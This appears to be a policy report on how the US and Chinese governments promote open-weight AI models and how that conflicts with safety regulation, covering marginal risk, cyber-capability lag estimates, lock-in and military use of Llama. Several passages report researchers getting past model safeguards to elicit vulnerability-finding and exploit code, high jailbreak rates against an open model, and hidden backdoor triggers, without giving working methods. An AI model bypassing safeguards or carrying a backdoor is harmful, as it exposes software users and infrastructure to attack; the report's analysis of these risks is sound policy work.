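# Government Promotion of Domestic Open AI Models and Its Relation to Safety Regulation

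## Open-weight models and the limits of control after release

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Public authorities in the United States, China, the European Union and South Korea have adopted or debated measures to promote such models from their own companies, partly in the hope that the rest of the world will build on them. They also want the power to test, restrict or withdraw dangerous models. These aims conflict because nobody can recall a model once the public has copied it, whereas a company can switch off a model that it runs as a service.

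### What a developer publishes

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts billions of these weights until the outputs improve. For a leading model, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), while copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

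With a closed model, the developer or a licensed host keeps the weights, and users send requests through an app or code. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, works this way. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), but the altered copy stays on the host's machines.

An open-weight release gives users a copy of the model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, has been available to download since 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked it first among open-weight models at the start of December and Fable 5.2 first among closed ones.

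In the strict sense, an open source model must also come with its code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study and rebuild it, under a free licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a Swiss national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. Such releases are rare. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none included the required information about training data. People often call these models open source anyway, which matters once a law attaches an exemption to the term.

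### The tools of promotion

Industrial policy is government action meant to build up a chosen domestic industry. For AI the main tools are these:

- Grants: the state pays a company or university to train or release a model.
- Computing: the state lends or subsidises processors, which are among the largest costs of training.
- Purchasing: ministries and armed forces buy from domestic developers. This can matter a good deal to an open developer, who earns nothing from a free download.
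- Export promotion: officials help domestic firms to finance and sell models, chips and cloud services abroad.
- Barriers to foreign products: bans, tariffs or security reviews keep rivals out of the home market or out of government offices. They are hard to enforce against a file that anyone can copy.
- Exemptions from rules: the state spares favoured models a duty that others bear, such as testing or reporting.

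A state can require a safety test as a condition of funding, but it cannot make the same trade when it offers an exemption from oversight, because the exemption gives up the power to require the test. Bengio and colleagues record proposals for stricter testing of open-weight models before release, as well as proposals for relief from reporting requirements.

### When someone finds a dangerous capability

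The operator of a closed model can cut off access after release, as events in June 2026 showed. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of security partners, Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

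Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and service resumed the next day, as Bove confirmed in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

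If the flaw had turned up in a published model instead, the developer could watch for misuse on its own service but not in copies running elsewhere. It could issue a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it, and products that other firms had already built on the old weights would keep the flaw. It could also close its service and ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take the files down. Bengio and colleagues think takedowns are a significant barrier to casual users. A determined actor will still find a copy that someone has stored or reposted.

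Some safeguards do travel with the weights, chiefly training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can remove them. In many cases attackers hardly need to. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor. Government testers found much the same with another Chinese model, though: in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the safeguards of Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute; CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body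 that evaluates AI models.)

Developers can lose control of closed models too. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model's safeguards fully resistant to bypasses. Thieves could also steal the weights, which would create the risks of an open release without its precautions, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

Nearly all the useful safety work on an open model therefore comes before publication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws this conclusion because release is irreversible. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report is ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though this may weaken some useful abilities. It can also give auditors full access, or release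 in stages. Z.ai took some of these steps in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening, with early access for selected security partners. Fasano and colleagues measured their bypass rates after that effort. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Eleven days is a short time to test a model, especially if the results are meant to influence decisions.

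### Marginal risk

The usual test of whether a release is a bad idea is its marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. If people can already easily get the same help from existing models and tools, the marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the model looks on its own.

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model depends on what is already available. An equally capable model that anyone can download is a good baseline, but a closed one is a poor baseline if its safeguards stop the people one is worried about. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December 2026 with a lower general score than Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for almost a month. If general scores are any guide to dangerous abilities, Ergo added little risk. By this reasoning, a country that is catching up can promote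 open models at low marginal risk, but the country whose open models lead cannot. Closed developers also use this argument. In the June dispute, Anthropic pointed out that many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

The first of two serious difficulties is measurement. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with such baselines, and a comparison on release day misses what later modification makes possible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the added risk from open weights, relative to closed ones, as unclear. The second difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues stress, is that small risks accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raised the yearly chance of some serious attack by half a percentage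 point over the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total increase would be five points. Each release also becomes part of the baseline used to justify the next.

While an ability exists only in closed models, defenders with access can use it to find and repair weaknesses, so the later open release does less damage. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached attackers. After finding a flaw, defenders still have to fix it and get the fix to users. *Open-weight models*, a page of dated measurements from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000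 each. Developers had published these fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

### How long the delay lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the most detailed public estimate for cyber abilities, found that leading open-weight models perform like frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

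AISI tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and a simulated corporate network. The short tasks ranged from work for a technically literate novice to work for someone with ten years in security, and the models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated network, called "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, which is the source of the upper figure. AISI regards this as the weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. When a model stalls partway, it is also unclear whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain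 a long plan. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected real network would have. The testers made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, but in overall ability it rated it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The earlier figure of less than one year, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also concerned general ability and was based on Epoch AI's index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score.

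| Date of estimate | Source | Ability | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months on average |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | General | Less than 1 year |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

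These numbers come from different methods, so they do not form a trend line. Raschka, for instance, takes the best open model's score and counts the days since a public closed model first reached it. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared them with private tests and concluded that they understate it by almost half.

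An average can also hide complete failure on the hardest tasks. When AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41. But on 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi's successor now matched the closed frontier of June on new simulated networks, and that the gap had "broadly held". Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one small network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5. Neither model completed the hardest network.

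Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can shorten the delay. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so keeping a model closed gives only partial protection, and the closed developer has to spot the traffic and ban the accounts. Distillation cannot teach the weaker model answers that the stronger one refuses to give. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness in cyber, which would make sense if safeguards had withheld the relevant answers, but this is conjecture.

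### What openness does for safety

Anyone can examine an open-weight model, with or without its developer's approval. Some safety research, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team, requires access to the weights. A fixed copy also lets a second group repeat a test on exactly the same model, whereas a provider may change a hosted model between tests. Having more examiners makes it more likely that someone will notice a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. Attackers can also study open models for weaknesses that similar closed models share. Examiners who have only the weights must still guess what is in the training data.

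Defenders use open-weight models as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Closed models can be awkward for this kind of work because a request to find a vulnerability looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, and Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a related case for GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source maintainers should also have advanced tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them.

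Commentators disagree about how far this offsets the help to attackers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Cheap defensive tools help only organisations with the staff to use them, so the critic's argument is stronger for hospitals and Delangue's is stronger for software companies.

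Open weights also remove a single point of failure. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data there, and no provider can alter or retire that model. On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers worldwide lost access to Fable 5 because of an order about foreign nationals. Anyone running Kimi K2.7 on their own hardware would have been unaffected, even if the order had concerned Kimi.

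## The United States AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the case for American open models

Open models appeal to foreign companies and governments that would rather not depend on Washington, because no provider can switch them off. On 23 July 2025, almost a year before the dispute over Fable 5, the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which made it federal policy to encourage American developers to release such models.

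### What the administration asked for

In the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House gives practical and strategic reasons to favour open models. Startups can adapt them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and agencies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The White House also argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It concludes that America needs its own leading open models, "founded on American values".

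The instructions to agencies are modest by comparison:

- Help to create a financial market for computing, so that a startup or university can buy processor time without signing a long contract.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme.
- Build a permanent organisation to run that programme.
- Publish a new national plan for AI research.
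- Bring companies together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

None of these directs an agency to train, buy or fund an open model, although public money and computing followed later. The White House also left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had helped to write a submission to the White House, wrote on the day the plan came out that the government can do little except stay out of the way if the models are to come from companies like OpenAI and Google. In that article, Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, he called for investment in new organisations whose commercial interests don't conflict with giving a strong model away. He has a stake in this, since he runs a campaign for that kind of project.

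The main orders on testing are in a different part of the plan, on diplomacy and security. They direct CAISI to work "in partnership with" developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI must also look for backdoors in rivals' models. A passage on free speech directs it to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

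Because the tests are a partnership, developers can decline them. The administration did not make testing a condition of release or of the help it offered open developers. It also did not say what should happen if CAISI found a dangerous ability in a model about to be published. If a result arrives after release, a company can still act on it when the model is closed. The White House justified the tests by saying that American models lead, so their risks are a preview of what adversaries will soon possess, but when an American company publishes such a model's weights, adversaries have the model the same day.

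Developers have mostly not filled this gap themselves. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none. Developers were not required to follow these approaches, but the results suggest that voluntary testing is limited.

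### From monitoring to promotion

Two years earlier, the argument in Washington had been about whether to restrict open models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 warned that people could remove the safeguards from published weights. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) describe other proposals, including a Senate plan to license AI developers and a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in open-model developers, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and stands to gain if governments promote open models and regulate them lightly. They think this early hostility probably pushed American developers towards closed models. It may have, but Lambert offers the simpler explanation that releasing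 an open model doesn't have much business value.

Biden's order also required the Commerce Department to study the question. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency judged open models by their marginal risk and concluded that the evidence could neither justify restrictions nor rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, through compulsory audits if necessary, measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew. The agency admitted that this approach had a weakness, because evidence of danger might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. Restrictions could then apply only to later models.

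The NTIA report already contains much of the later strategic case for open models. NTIA reasoned that if other countries could use good American models, they might not spend the money to build their own industries. They would also use rivals' models less, and the United States would have more say over global norms. The agency also identified a risk that "countries of concern" would use the same models for military and intelligence work, and so get around American controls on chip exports. The open-model section of the Action Plan includes the benefits but omits this risk.

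CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warned in June 2024 that weakening Western open-source AI would let China extend its influence into the world's AI infrastructure. Ben Brooks, a former policy chief at the open-model developer Stability AI, urged the incoming Trump administration in *The Hill* to use open models to "establish lasting dependencies on U.S. talent, capital and industry".

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasoned almost as well as the best American ones. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Ramaswamy and Perault say that lawmakers now saw why American open developers had to compete. R1 made the existing argument for American open models urgent, because a foreign developer who couldn't get a strong American open model could now download a strong Chinese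 one.

The plan's support for open models surprised people. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) noted that members of the administration had worried about China benefiting from shared American knowledge and about American startups using DeepSeek. But the change from Biden's policy was smaller than it looked, because neither administration restricted open weights. At the end of Biden's term, his officials explicitly excluded them from an export rule on AI models because they judged that the benefits outweighed the risks at the time.

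### The strategic argument

Advocates rarely set their case out in full. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers choose models that they can download and adapt.
2. Tools, skills and derivative models (models made by modifying another one) gather around a popular model.
3. This makes it costly to switch to a different one.
4. The country that supplies the model gains sales, influence over the values and security of what others build, and a say in technical standards.
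5. The state should therefore help domestic open models to win.

Ramaswamy and Perault call the prize the "default layer" of AI development. Jamison (2026) writes more bluntly in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that a country can spread its technology so widely that the rest of the world "gets hooked".

### How developers choose

Many developers choose open models, but the usual statistics don't show that openness is the reason. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones, but this shows only which open models are popular among people who already use open models. They also report that open Chinese models reached 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025. That figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and whose customers are unusually likely to compare alternatives.

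Individual cases suggest that price and quality matter most. Cursor, the American maker of a coding tool, built a product on the Chinese model Kimi. According to Quartz, Kimi had done best in Cursor's evaluations, and the product cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Openness helps explain the low price, since any hosting company can offer the same weights and compete on cost. It also made it possible for Cursor to download and retrain the model. But many of these customers would presumably switch back to a closed model if it were cheap enough.

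There is better evidence that developers cluster around a favourite when they make derivative models. Just Security counts more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Qwen's share of newly made derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. In about two years, the cluster moved from American models, above all Meta's Llama, to a Chinese one. This shift is encouraging for an American government that wants to win developers back, but it also suggests that the government could not count on keeping them. Many derivatives are also experiments that nobody uses, and Just Security cautions that downloads do not automatically become products or revenue.

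### Can a model lock anyone in?

For a simple application, changing models is easy. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, a blog post on the commercial position of AI companies, notes that an engineer can often swap one model's interface for another's and keep the same prompt. Many hosts of open models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the change may require only a new web address and model name. Someone then has to check that the answers are still good, which could take an afternoon or a few weeks, depending on how much the application's accuracy matters.

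Switching models takes more work for a company that has fine-tuned one. Its fine-tuning fits only the original weights, so it has to repeat the training on the new model, though it can reuse its training data and tests, which are usually the hard part to assemble. Switching is harder still for a hospital whose regulator has approved a specific version, or for a manufacturer that has compressed a model to run on a particular chip, so these users are somewhat locked in.

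It's less clear what power the developer of an open model has over its users. A software company whose customers cannot leave can raise its prices or threaten to cut them off, but an open model's developer can do neither because its users already have the model file. It can only withhold the next version. That would hurt users because models go out of date quickly, but their obvious response is to switch to another developer's newer model.

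The threat becomes serious if the good alternatives disappear as well. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from an Indian policy research centre, lists lock-in among several thresholds after which Beijing may start to restrict its companies' releases, probably from late 2028. Beijing might delay releases abroad or limit access to the most capable models. The paper advises India to keep using both American and Chinese models so that it depends on neither. This is sensible, and it's practical because models are fairly easy to swap.

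Advocates of open models also make the opposite claim to customers. In July 2026 a large group of companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that open weights assure organisations that they will not become locked into a single provider. Ramaswamy and Perault recommend open models to government buyers for the same reason, in the essay where they warn that America will lose long-run influence if developers settle on Chinese ones.

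One can try to reconcile the two claims by noting that a company that builds on Llama can run it on any cloud, so it does not depend on Meta, but its staff may still be used to Llama and its software may be built around it. This tie is much weaker than "lasting dependencies" suggests, and Qwen's rise shows that it did little to keep users on Llama.

### Linux and Android

Earlier open software spread around the world too, and its suppliers ended up with very different amounts of control.

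Linux, the operating system kernel that Linus Torvalds first released in 1991, runs most of the world's servers. Anyone may copy and change it, and no company or state can withdraw it. American firms have made a lot of money by selling products and services that go with it. IBM paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, which sells a supported version, and American cloud companies rent out Linux machines by the hour. Foreign firms are free to do the same. The US government has gained only a little leverage from Linux. In October 2024 the kernel's maintainers removed about a dozen Russians from their official list to comply with sanctions, but Russia could still use and modify the software.

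Google kept much more control over Android. It publishes the core code but licenses its app store, maps and other services separately. For years it licensed the store to phone makers only if they also installed Google's search app and browser and agreed not to sell phones with unapproved versions of Android. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over these terms and related payments. The arrangement also gave the US government leverage. When the United States restricted exports to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in May 2019, Google stopped supplying its services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open code, but its phones sold badly outside China without Google's apps, and it developed its own operating system.

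An open model by itself is closer to Linux, because the file works without its developer's cooperation. But rival companies and volunteers maintain Linux together, while very few organisations can afford to train the successor to a leading model. Users have to wait for the developer to do it, which works in the developer's favour. To get control like Google's, the developer would still have to tie the free model to something it sells, such as a cloud service or a stronger closed model. The administration proposes something similar elsewhere in the plan, with export packages that combine American hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Customers who bought such a package would stay mainly because of the chips and the cloud contract.

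### What the supplier's country gains

Most of the money from an open model goes to the companies that sell the chips and host the model, and these can be from a different country than the model. American cloud companies, for example, host Chinese models. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, observes that Nvidia benefits when many separate organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. This is true whether the model is Llama or Qwen. Which country's open model wins probably matters less to American sales than the strategic argument implies.

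The values built into a model reach its users to some extent, because most never change its default behaviour. Users who want something different can retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Someone could just as well train an American model to avoid such questions, and NTIA conceded that applications built on American weights would not necessarily preserve democratic values.

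The security argument is stronger but narrower. A developer could hide a backdoor in a model, meaning a behaviour that appears only when someone supplies a secret trigger. Just Security describes the fear that a foreign state could use one to spy on companies or manipulate critical infrastructure. This is a good reason for a country to have a trustworthy open model for its own sensitive systems, and perhaps for its allies', but that model doesn't need to be the most popular in the world.

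The evidence on standards so far is mostly about intentions. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that cheap and capable open models underpin China's AI diplomacy, including its creation of WAICO, a new international AI organisation through which it hopes to set norms together with developing countries. A popular model surely helps Beijing get other governments to listen, but a government that uses Kimi may not back China's preferred rules.

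A large national gain from open models would justify public support only if there were also reason to think that companies wouldn't release enough of them unaided. Lambert's point about the lack of business value is one such reason, since a release that loses its developer money might still benefit the country.

Open release can also have a strategic benefit that doesn't depend on lock-in. Times Higher Education's *Moats are still shallow, stakes are much higher* describes the tactic of giving away what a rival sells, so that the rival's main asset loses its value. This suits China, whose competitors charge for closed models, much better than the United States, where a strong free American model would mainly undercut American companies.

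### Soft power, customers and partners

Soft power is the ability to get others to want what you want through attraction rather than threats or payments. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) apply the idea to open models in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They argue that the rivalry between the United States and China extends beyond national security and is increasingly about influence over the global AI ecosystem. Both governments have published action plans that call for open models. To counter the influence China hopes to gain, Daniels and Dohmen recommend stronger American support for open models, recalibrated export controls, and incentives for companies to choose permissive licences.

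This account holds even if models are easy to swap, since a country can earn goodwill from people who remain free to switch. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, told Noema that African countries have adopted DeepSeek and other Chinese models far more widely than American ones, and he compared the effect to that of Hollywood's storytelling. Adoption is easy to count, but influence would show up as a change in what a government or public wants, which is much harder to trace to a language model.

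American policy may also undermine the goodwill it seeks. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the administration treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China will supply with the full range of AI technology. The institute compares the proposed export packages to Microsoft Office's long hold over its customers. It thinks the White House assumes that partners lack the money, infrastructure and talent to deploy AI across their societies on their own, even when good open models are available. The European Union, India, Canada and Brazil have all begun to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, so they may not welcome the offer.

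Most of this criticism applies to the packages. Chatham House itself sees the open models as a possible opportunity for countries like Britain, which could build on them without upsetting Washington. These countries would still need computing power to run the models, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. A country that runs a downloaded American model on rented American processors does not depend on the developer for access to the model, but it still depends on American computing power.

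The Fable dispute made this problem worse. CEPA's *Why China's Open Source Message Wins* says many countries see the American offer as closed models on terms that Washington can change at any time. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argues that the June 2026 shutdown proved the government had a "kill switch" and so undermined its own campaign for worldwide adoption. American open models would remove this worry, but only because the government could not shut them down after release. The more the administration relies on them to win users abroad, the more its safety policy depends on measures taken before release, where the Action Plan calls for the least.

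### Equipping rivals

The foreign users of American open models include armed forces. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters on 1 November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to create a military tool called ChatBIT. The tool was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army. They hoped that later versions would help with strategic planning and command decisions.

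The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* found several similar projects. Researchers at the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at Norinco, an arms manufacturer under American sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in training exercises.

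Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop such use. The Jamestown Foundation calls such terms "paper tigers", which seems fair because a licence can deter a company that fears a lawsuit in an American court, but not the People's Liberation Army.

It is unclear how much the Chinese military gained. The ChatBIT team's main evidence was that their model beat Vicuna-13B, a small academic model also built on Llama, on tests that largely measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. They had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

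Reports also disagree about which Llama model they used. Reuters named Llama 2 but gave its release date as February 2023, when Meta introduced the first Llama. If they used the first, the episode is an odd example of the dangers of open release, because Meta had offered those weights only to approved researchers and somebody leaked them online about a week later.

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and three colleagues from both parties had already introduced a bill that addressed the worry. U.S. Congress' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, would have allowed the president to require a Commerce Department licence to export a "covered" AI system, including its weights. Commerce would have had a year to define the term. Until then it would have included any system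 that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, such as helping people to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A system would have counted even if its developer had added safeguards, or if it lacked the dangerous ability but someone could foreseeably modify it to acquire one.

The bill would have affected open models most, although it does not single them out. A closed developer can refuse customers in particular countries, but someone who posts weights online exports them everywhere and cannot tell who is downloading them. Unless Commerce had granted a worldwide licence, the requirement would have effectively banned publishing covered models.

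Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) supported the bill as a way to stop China from exploiting American innovation. The committee approved the bill 43 to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). After the Reuters story, McCaul called the bill necessary to keep American AI out of China's hands. The House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

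Within a week of the Reuters report, Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* replied with two arguments. The first was that China already had models as good as or better than American open ones, so an old Llama gave its military little. This argument about marginal risk was a good one by late 2024. The second was that restrictions would give the world market to China. This is the strategic argument again, and it is only as strong as its premises about switching costs and influence. Center for AI Policy's *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance* added that export controls would do nothing about misuse inside the United States and would make American technology harder for other countries to use. It proposed that developers carry out and document a risk assessment before each open release.

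*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a stronger version of the objection than the ChatBIT example. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and published the model's weights in July 2024. At the time, the American government barred the sale of those chips to China. A Chinese laboratory could download the weights and get the product of all that computing without owning any of the hardware. It would have skipped one of the most expensive steps, though the export controls would still have some effect because it would need chips to run the model and to train a successor.

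At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's armed forces have little to gain from downloading a weaker American one. The Action Plan is meant to help American companies retake the lead among open models. In the plan, the administration ordered stricter enforcement of the chip controls but let developers decide whether to publish their weights. If American companies do retake the lead, the Chinese military will be able to download their models too.

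## China's support for open models, their spread abroad and its security controls

Chinese companies built the lead in open models that the Trump administration hopes to overturn. They had commercial reasons for publishing their weights, and the Chinese state encouraged them but directly funded little of the work. In 2026, officials in Beijing began to work out how they might stop a release they considered dangerous.

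### Company strategy and state policy

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), finds that state support for open models went mainly into creating good conditions for them and much less into subsidies for their developers. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, seems to have succeeded with little or no direct help from the state. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention.

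Developers hope to earn money from services around their free models. Alibaba runs China's leading cloud service, and a company that adopts Qwen may well rent Alibaba's machines to run it. Singapore's national AI programme has chosen Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model, which could bring Alibaba customers from across South-East Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud service. DeepSeek reportedly installs its models on the premises of public bodies instead, and by March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies in China had adopted localised versions. Meinhardt and colleagues think it's still uncertain how lucrative these services will be.

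Competition also pushed companies towards open release, because it became hard to charge for a model once several rivals had published similarly strong ones under permissive licences. Baidu's chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) also points to the chip shortage. A laboratory with too few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other firms can run the model for users. American export controls caused much of the shortage, so they may have encouraged the open releases that now worry Washington.

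State support dates back to 2017, when China's national AI plan endorsed open-source development as a way to pool the country's talent and data. A more recent policy encourages universities to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when assessing academics. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, lists financial support. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, though data centres there were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity. The government also subsidises the use of models that are already cheap.

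Luong describes all this as "state-directed" and observes that the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025 as state support increased. The number of American open models grew from 213 to 622 over the same period. But ChatGPT was also released in 2022, and Chinese laboratories could soon build on Meta's Llama, so the growth could easily have happened without the state.

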